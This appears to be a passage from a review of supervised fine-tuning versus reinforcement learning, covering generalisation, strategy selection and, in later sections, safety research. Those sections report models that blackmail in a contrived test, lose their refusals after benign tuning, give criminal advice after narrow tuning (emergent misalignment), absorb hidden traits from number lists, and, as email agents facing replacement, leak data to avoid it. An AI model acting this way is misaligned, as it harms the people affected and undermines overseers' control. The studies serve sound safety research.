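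Response length helps explain the dip. Early in training, Ren and colleagues' model had learned to write at length but not to reach a conclusion. Its responses to science questions averaged 23,300 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, so many must have been cut off, as in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments. By the end of training, Ren and colleagues' model was writing less than half as much and checking its work more often in the answers it got right.

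A learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.00005 made the problem worse, and the IFEval score was still 41.6% after two epochs. Training can also go too far. When the researchers doubled the learning rate, never lowered it and trained for 16 epochs, scores fell broadly again, including in mathematics.

The recovery is less general than the Qwen results suggest. Granite-4.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3% after eight epochs, even as its coding score rose from 7.8% to 43.8%. InternLM2.5-20B also finished below its starting IFEval score. With longer training, reasoning transferred in all these models after initially appearing not to, but instruction following didn't always recover.

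### What has to be in the data, and in the model

Ren and colleagues then kept the eight-epoch schedule and changed the training data. The first two rows below use the same problems and final solutions, with and without the chain of thought that led to them. The NuminaMath solutions to those problems were written by humans, and many are short or missing steps. Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

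| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | Coding | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with chain of thought | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with chain of thought | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

A researcher who tested only NuminaMath would conclude that SFT fails to generalise and even to teach mathematics.

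The Countdown result is the most direct challenge to Chu and colleagues, because Countdown is very similar to their card game. SFT on long Countdown solutions nearly tripled the model's score on competition mathematics and also improved its coding and science scores. The solutions contain almost no mathematical knowledge beyond arithmetic, but in them the solver repeatedly tries an approach, checks it and goes back. The model evidently learned to do this more often on other tasks. Chu and colleagues' SFT data contained no long chains of thought from which a model could learn this.

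However, Ren and colleagues test whether a way of working carries over to new subjects, while Chu and colleagues test whether a model follows a rule that contradicts its training. A model could pass one test and fail the other, and Ren and colleagues never changed the rules of Countdown.

Weak base models gained much less. After the same training on mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 5.7% to 5.0% on AIME and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA Diamond. Its responses there stayed near 28,000 tokens. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it reached the length limit. It did improve on some easier tests. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

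Model size alone didn't determine the outcome. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started much lower in mathematics, and training on Countdown raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. These results agree with the finding that small student models often learn little from long reasoning.

The same training also made the model less safe. A judge found that it fully complied with 53.7% of harmful requests, up from 20.0% before training. After training on the final solutions alone, the figure was 23.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that this too is generalisation, because a model that has learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles may do the same with its own tendency to refuse.

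Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, using the same batch size and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, with 66.0% against 19.7% on AIME. But Huan and colleagues' RL run reached 55.7% from the same base model, so the GRPO run was probably far from the best that RL can do. The comparison doesn't support a general advantage for SFT, and Ren and colleagues don't claim one.

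### As many rollouts as RL

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that the usual comparison gives RL more data than SFT. In their RL run, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight responses to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems. A typical SFT dataset has one response per problem, so RL gets eight times as many examples.

They tested the models on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. The base model averaged 33.8 and the RL-trained model 43.8. For SFT, they varied the number of responses and the model that generated them.

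| Who wrote the SFT responses | One correct response per problem | About 138,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% the RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With one response per problem, a 70/30 mixture did best, scoring 40.1, still well below RL. With as many responses as RL had used, SFT on the RL-trained model's output matched RL, and the 90/10 mixture did slightly better.

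The evidence supports treating the last result as a tie. The lead is only 0.6 points, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50, and it scored 42.6 to RL's 42.5.

The tie also depended on RL, because an RL-trained model wrote most of every SFT dataset that came close to matching RL. Training on 138,000 responses from the larger Qwen3-14B alone brought the average to only 36.7. A developer therefore can't use this method to avoid RL, though one RL run could supply data for several SFT runs. The result does show that the SFT loss can produce a model that generalises about as well as an RL-trained one if the data is right. This agrees with the earlier evidence that training on a model's own responses is what protects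 it from forgetting.

Of the 138,000 responses, 71% ended in a wrong answer. Hou and colleagues included them because RL also trains on wrong responses, though RL makes such responses less likely and SFT makes them more likely. Two grading models rated the intermediate steps right or mostly right in 91% and 82% of a sample. Replacing about 10,000 wrong responses with new correct ones barely changed the result (43.4 compared with 43.7).

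When the researchers kept computation fixed, training for more epochs on fewer responses gave a lower average score outside mathematics than training on more responses. The smaller datasets are therefore unlikely to have done worse only because they got less training.

MMLU-Pro and a related test, MMLU-Pro+, account for more than 70% of the original gap between the two models' averages over all 12 tests. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B response per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on MMLU-Pro+, while the RL-trained model scored 45.7% and 31.8%. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score around 10%. As with HaluEval in the earlier study, scores far below chance suggest that the scoring program found no readable answer. Failing to answer in the required form is a defect, but "memorisation" describes it poorly.

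### Learning from the right problems

RL with GRPO also, in effect, selects problems of medium difficulty, which ordinary SFT doesn't do. GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all the responses are right or all are wrong. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection and proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap.

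Hou and colleagues found some evidence for the same idea. When they trained only on the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL, SFT did about as well in mathematics as it had with the full set, and better outside mathematics. The smaller dataset left out the problems that the model had never solved, whose solutions it may only have been able to imitate.

### Which strategies each method keeps

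Hou and colleagues think additional responses help because they contain unusual methods. They had a model label the methods in each response, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, which produced 138 labels. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. One response per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and eight responses per problem covered 132.

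On MMLU-Pro, a model trained only on responses that used common methods gave 40 correct answers that used rare methods, while a model trained on ordinary data gave 108. The counts support the idea that SFT models reuse what was in their training data, but they don't show how much the rare methods contributed to overall accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues offer a more general theory. They split a response into the choice of a strategy and the work of carrying it out, and they ask what each training method does to the choice. For a new question x′, the theory adds up the support each strategy received in training, counting similar training questions more heavily. Write S for the strategies with the most support, M for those that actually work on x′, and π₀ for the base model's probabilities. After RL, the chance of choosing a strategy that works is

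π₀(S ∩ M | x′) / π₀(S | x′)

RL keeps every strategy that would work on a training question and drops the rest. The strategies it keeps stay in the same proportions to one another as in the base model. SFT works the same way, but it keeps only the strategies used in the training answers.

Suppose a base model uses algebra on 50% of questions, enumeration (trying every case) on 30% and estimation on 20%. Algebra and enumeration both solve all the training problems, estimation solves none, and the teacher's answers always use algebra. If the new questions are equally similar to all the training ones, the theory predicts these probabilities:

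| | Algebra | Enumeration | Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After RL | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| After SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 |

RL has helped on a new task that only enumeration can solve, whereas SFT has removed that strategy. Both have removed estimation, which a different task might need, so RL does not guarantee transfer. It can suppress a strategy that the training problems never rewarded, which is how Cheng and colleagues explain the losses they observed after RL on mathematics. SFT would match RL in this example if the teacher had also used enumeration, which is more likely with a larger and more varied dataset.

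Hou and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer network. If a question has K valid methods, SFT generalises to those that make up at least 1/log K of the training answers and fails at least half the time on those that make up less than 1/K. For 100 methods, these thresholds would be about 22% and 1%, and the result doesn't cover methods between them. RL learns all the methods equally.

That last claim depends on where the network starts. In Hou and colleagues' proof, it begins with no preference among methods and RL preserves that balance, but a pretrained model has strong preferences. Cheng and colleagues' theory also assumes a tiny penalty for moving away from the base model. Without that penalty, RL in the example would end up using algebra alone, as SFT does. Hou and colleagues' RL run had no such penalty, yet its responses covered 137 of the 138 methods, presumably because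 training stopped long before the model could settle on a single method and because different problems favour different methods.

### SFT as preparation for RL

Most developers use both methods, so they need to know what kind of SFT prepares a model for RL. Chu and colleagues considered SFT necessary in their experiments because it made the model's output regular enough for a program to check. If the program can't read any of the model's answers, the model gets no reward. Base models pretrained on plenty of instruction data may not need this step, and both Huan's and Hou's teams ran RL directly on Qwen base models.

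High test scores after SFT may be a poor guide to the gains from RL, a warning Hou and colleagues attribute to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). A developer choosing among several SFT models may therefore not get the best result from RL by picking the one with the highest scores.

For example, suppose two models each get 50% of answers right. The first solves half the problems every time and never solves the rest, while the second has a 50% chance of solving each problem. With eight responses per problem, GRPO gets no signal from the first model, because every group of responses is all right or all wrong. About 99% of the second model's groups contain both right and wrong responses, so RL has something to reinforce. SFT that raises the probability of one reference answer can push a model towards the first case.

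Yu and colleagues describe several methods that try to prevent this. Some raise the probability of the reference tokens but preserve the relative probabilities of the alternatives, while others give extra weight to tokens about which the model is uncertain. A developer who plans to stop after SFT may want a sharper imitation of the data than one who plans to continue with RL.

Other methods combine SFT and RL instead of running them in sequence. Some add the two losses together and change their weights during training. Others use RL on problems the model can sometimes solve and SFT on those it always fails, where RL would get no signal. This avoids training the model to imitate answers to problems it can already solve in its own way.

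Claims that such combinations beat ordinary SFT followed by RL need careful checking. Researchers found in 2026 that software bugs had weakened some of the SFT-then-RL baselines, so methods compared with those baselines looked better than they were. An earlier bug, the gradient accumulation error found in 2024, had gone unnoticed for years in widely used training code.

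## Does supervised fine-tuning make a model safe, and how can it fail?

In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini's safety comes largely from SFT rather than from the preference training or RL that most developers add afterward. They trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only SFT, using Gemini's own SFT data. On safety tests, the resulting models behaved much like the production versions.

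### Gemini after SFT alone

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the models on five groups of tests:

- ODCV, a benchmark that tests whether a model breaks rules to reach a target when it is under pressure to perform.
- Single-prompt dilemmas, for which a judge model decides how often the model chooses wrongly and how often it seems aware of being tested.
- Standard safety prompts, which measure unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.
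- A programming task in which the model has to improve an algorithm timed by a script it can't edit, and a judge counts the runs in which it cheats.
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with judge models looking for unwanted behaviour in the model's reasoning and answers.

The researchers call the scores of the SFT-only and production models "remarkably similar" across the tests. They give each score a 95% confidence interval, which covers uncertainty in the test but not differences a second training run might produce. They also expect many of the problems flagged in the user prompts to be false alarms, which could hide a real difference between the models.

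They warn against applying the result to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini. In Becker and colleagues' test, Olmo 3 7B refused far more requests after DPO than after SFT alone, which is a reason for caution.

The comparison also leaves out the untuned base models, so it can't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining, and the researchers credit the two together. Matching the production model doesn't make a model safe, since both could share the same faults. One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety RL may be weak. RL could also influence the results indirectly, because a teacher model trained with RL can pass on the effects of that training through the SFT responses it generates.

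### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, developers should be able to prevent it by deleting the examples that show it. In a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, the Google DeepMind team reports that this often works poorly. They studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT and that other models lack:

- Negative emotion. The researchers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
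- Date confusion. The model summarises documents dated 2026, and a judge counts how often it doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 prompts.
- Blackmail. In a highly contrived scenario, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, and a judge counts how often it does.

The team considered seven explanations for the failure of filtering:

1. Simple generalisation: the filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model develops a stronger form from them.
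2. Subliminal learning: the teacher's responses pass on its traits even when their content has nothing to do with those traits.
3. A persona from pretraining: the model has read about Gemini on the web. When SFT teaches it that it is Gemini, it takes on other traits it associates with the name.
4. A persona from post-training: the model infers from the SFT data what sort of assistant would write such responses, and that sort of assistant also has the trait.
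5. Underspecification: the SFT prompts don't show how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
6. Bad prompts: some prompts make a model generalise strangely however good the responses are, as might happen if it trained only on trick questions.
7. Lock-in during pretraining: any SFT data at all would produce an assistant with the trait.

To choose between them, the researchers tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only which model wrote the responses. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the tuned model still showed date confusion and blackmailed. These traits did not persist with Olmo 3's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Tests with responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 confirmed that it mattered which model wrote the responses.

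This rules out lock-in during pretraining for both traits, because different responses to the same prompts removed them. Underspecification and bad prompts can't be the main cause either, since both traits survived a complete change of prompts. The team also considers a single Gemini persona from pretraining an unlikely cause, because the three traits behaved differently. Their evidence against subliminal learning is that Flash and Pro started pretraining from different random weights, and that the student differed from its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showing less date confusion but blackmailing more.

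The remaining explanations are simple generalisation and a persona from post-training. When the researchers mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They take this as weak evidence for a persona, though many mild examples could together produce the same curve.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, regardless of where the responses came from, so something in Gemini's SFT prompts, or in the responses to them, probably encourages it. Pretraining also seems to matter, because an Olmo base model trained on the same Olmo data showed significantly less negative emotion.

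The most useful experiment compared deleting prompts with changing their responses. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had responses that mentioned a date and 540 had responses that involved role-play. Using Gemini's responses for the date prompts and Olmo's for all the others was enough to cause date confusion. Reversing the sources eliminated the confusion, but deleting the date prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. The results followed the same pattern for role-play prompts and blackmail.

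Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a report dated March 2026, and the teacher's response questions the date. Deleting the pair leaves the student with no example of how to treat such a date, and the teacher's other responses still push it towards the teacher's habits. Replacing the response with a summary that accepts the date gives the student an example to learn from. The trait survived when these prompts were deleted, although the researchers call them necessary as well as sufficient for it. Replacing the responses with better ones removed the trait.

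Blackmail was easier to cause than date confusion. Almost every change to the training responses affected it, even when the change covered only 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused. The team attributes this to Gemini's tendency to role-play, saying that a model that picks up this tendency will also play along with the blackmail scenario. Olmo 3 is a poor comparison because it almost never noticed the opportunity to blackmail. When trained on Olmo's data, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than when trained on other data, but it was the least likely to act on it.

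### How harmless data weakens refusals

A model can also stop refusing harmful requests after training on data with no visible fault for a filter to detect. Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) by tuning two chat models for one epoch on ordinary instruction data. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

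| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, while more epochs didn't always do so.

The broadest recent measurements are in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, usually with LoRA on 1,600 examples. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

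The effect on safety depended heavily on the type of training data. In the seven models of the main experiment, LoRA fine-tuning weakened refusals in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 of 21 on Dolly and 15 of 21 on a set of coding instructions. School mathematics and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where school mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points. Training on long chains of thought may be riskier than training on short solutions, since Ren and colleagues found a large drop in safety after training on mathematical reasoning. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of five points apart, and sometimes as many as 26, so a developer can't assume that a second run will be as safe as the first.

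A model that complies more often may have stopped recognising harmful requests, or it may still recognise them and refuse less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the tuned versions. They measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

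d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

At the last token of the user's request, every tuned version kept at least 97% of the original separation, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. In the versions with weakened refusals, the gap between the two means had typically shrunk to 0.53 of its original size and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30. Together, these changes leave about 41% of the separation, close to the measured median. Across all versions, those whose compliance rose more tended to lose more separation (a rank correlation of −0.87).

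So a probe could still detect from the tuned models' activations which requests were harmful, but the link between that information and refusal had weakened. A probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar view by measuring how sensitive a model's refusals are to small changes in its weights. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the equivalent measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. In some models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the unsafe rate without further training, which suggests the model still had some basis for refusing.

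The two studies differ on where the change happens. Guo and colleagues place it mainly in the last layers, but in five of the eight models that Cao's team studied, the probes detected it by halfway through the network.

Researchers also disagree about whether a few examples cause most of the loss of safety. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), He and colleagues found in 2024 that over 70% of attacks succeeded after tuning on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones, compared with 13% after tuning on a random 100. Guo and colleagues found that random examples weakened safety about as much as examples chosen for high or low conflict with it. They had done their models' safety training themselves, and it may have been easier to undo than a large developer's. If so, filtering out risky examples might help when a model's safety training is robust but would do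 little when it is easily undone.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and narrow fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues found this second effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they tuned models on responses containing code with security vulnerabilities, and that the models then behaved badly on prompts unrelated to code. The effect was most noticeable in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

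Two controls help explain this effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, so tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code presented as educational did not produce it either, so the model seems to learn something from what the response implies about the assistant's intentions, and not just from the faulty code.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) extends the finding to wrong answers in many other narrow subjects. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. A copy tuned on bad advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Tuning on correct answers in the same subjects did not cause misalignment. The problem also appeared when the researchers used RL instead of SFT, rewarding a reasoning model for wrong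 answers, especially if the model had not already been trained to refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI's researchers looked for a cause using a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Chopra used to compare a model before and after SFT. One feature became much more active after training on wrong answers. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so they called it the "misaligned persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the tuned models' activations reduced them, which shows that the feature has a causal role. However, answers produced this way were sometimes incoherent.

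OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported in December 2025 that training on bad advice also weakens features that protect the model. The feature that weakened most is normally active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the tuned models. Cao's team found weakened refusals at the same point in the chat template, which suggests that SFT can do much of its damage where a model begins to act as the assistant.

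In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model raised misalignment to as much as 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories of villains and domination.

These results fit the persona selection model, the idea behind two of the Google team's seven hypotheses. Pretraining teaches a model many characters, and post-training selects one of them as the assistant. If the assistant in the fine-tuning data inserts security holes without warning, a malicious or sarcastic character explains that data well, and such a character would give bad advice elsewhere too. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't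 predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will account for all of the model's behavior.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival account, in which the training damages the model's general ability to represent characters. Models tuned on insecure code gave ratings that bunched near the top of the scale, while base models asked to play toxic characters gave more structured answers. If the tuning had only selected a toxic character, the two sets of answers should have been more alike.

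The effect is easy to reverse once developers notice it. In OpenAI's experiment, training on 120 examples of secure code brought a model tuned on insecure code back to 0% misalignment. A judge model scored its answers to general questions, so the result doesn't rule out misbehaviour in situations those questions didn't cover.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Insecure code is visibly bad data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems to contain nothing relevant. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the original method closely:

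1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any response that contains anything except such numbers and separators.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without that system prompt, goes through SFT on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
5. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

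Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves.

The result depended heavily on the set-up. For several animals, the effect was strongest at a medium LoRA rank. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while dolphins showed no effect at any rank. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The student also needed the same system prompt in testing as in training. Removing Qwen's usual prompt reduced the 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

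In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a teacher model's preference for an animal could pass to a student under full fine-tuning too. They used small base models, mostly of 160 million parameters. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common; earlier results had suggested that the two needed to start pretraining from the same random weights. For each student trained on numbers from a teacher with the preference, they trained control students on numbers from a teacher without it. They then counted how often the first student favoured the animal more than every control did.

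| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even in the weakest results, where initial weights and data order differed, 5,010 runs beat every control, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 586. But the typical effect between unrelated models was small, and the last column leaves out the runs that didn't beat the controls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of topics.

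This weakens one of the Google team's reasons for ruling out subliminal learning, which was that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The other reason, that Flash's scores didn't simply track its teacher's, still holds.

Part of the signal can be how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the data with one drawn at random, preserving only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives another explanation, in which the student learns a direction in its activations that has the same effect as the teacher's system prompt.

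On-policy distillation also passed on the teacher's preferences, and did so more consistently than training on the teacher's numbers. A student that writes its own training text can therefore still pick up bias from a teacher that supplies the probabilities.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that an ordinary check of the training text would miss all of this. They found that the gradients of such data correlate with the direction that gave the teacher its bias. This might allow a better check, but a developer would first need to know which bias to look for. Other studies from 2026 found that harmful training data can pass safety screening, and that diluting poisoned data with clean data can strengthen its effect.

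### Teaching the reasons first

If filters are unreliable, developers can try to make the model generalise better from good data, but the same examples can support several lessons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SFT data in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model could learn from this to prefer affordable things, American things or just certain cheeses.

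The method adds a stage between pretraining and SFT, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, the developers' account of how it should behave and why. In the cheese experiment, one Llama 3.1 8B base model trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and another trained on documents that attributed them to American values. Both then went through SFT on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

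The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by causing harm, such as by leaking company data. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of replacement can distort judgement. The SFT data contained only simple single-turn conversations.

Training on the documents and then applying SFT cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. SFT alone, on responses with chains of thought, left the rate at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents first also meant that the same result took 10 to 60 times less SFT data. In Qwen3-32B, however, SFT alone on chains of thought caught up when given up to 80,000 examples. Both methods then had rates close to zero, so a harder test would be needed to show whether the documents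 still help.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification. They started with five bare rules and added either the reasons behind them or an equal length of more detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but reasons worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons.

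Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the approach on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a document of desirable traits and generated forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with those traits. To produce the SFT data, the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer difficult requests for advice with the relevant traits in its system prompt, then removed the prompt before training. The team then ran four tests that put the model in unfamiliar situations, such as acting as therapist to a client with delusions or facing an auditor who applies pressure over five turns.

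SFT on this data improved all the safety results, some only mildly. The documents improved most of them and often added to the gain from SFT, while general ability stayed about the same. But the team first spent many weeks without getting positive results from the documents, and early versions often badly damaged the model's abilities. Some models could list the traits when asked but didn't act on them in conversation.

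The SFT data also caused problems. In one early version, the team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped, as did a program that searched for patterns shared by too many examples. Deleting examples again had a limited effect. After the team removed the responses that opened by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user, the share of such openings in the model's answers fell only from 52% to 41%.

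A different kind of document gave much weaker results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. Both copies then went through SFT and RL for reasoning, but no safety training. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On realistic conversations, the two copies scored similarly in most tests. On tasks that required taking actions, neither differed clearly from a model that had seen no such documents.

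This doesn't contradict the results for specifications. OpenAI's documents described what fictional systems did, and the model was not later trained to act on them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents alone also worked much less well than documents followed by SFT on the same values. Later training can also erase the benefit of the documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of that compassion, compared with 40% for a model instruction-tuned on the same values. The advantage disappeared after SFT on 5,000 unrelated examples.
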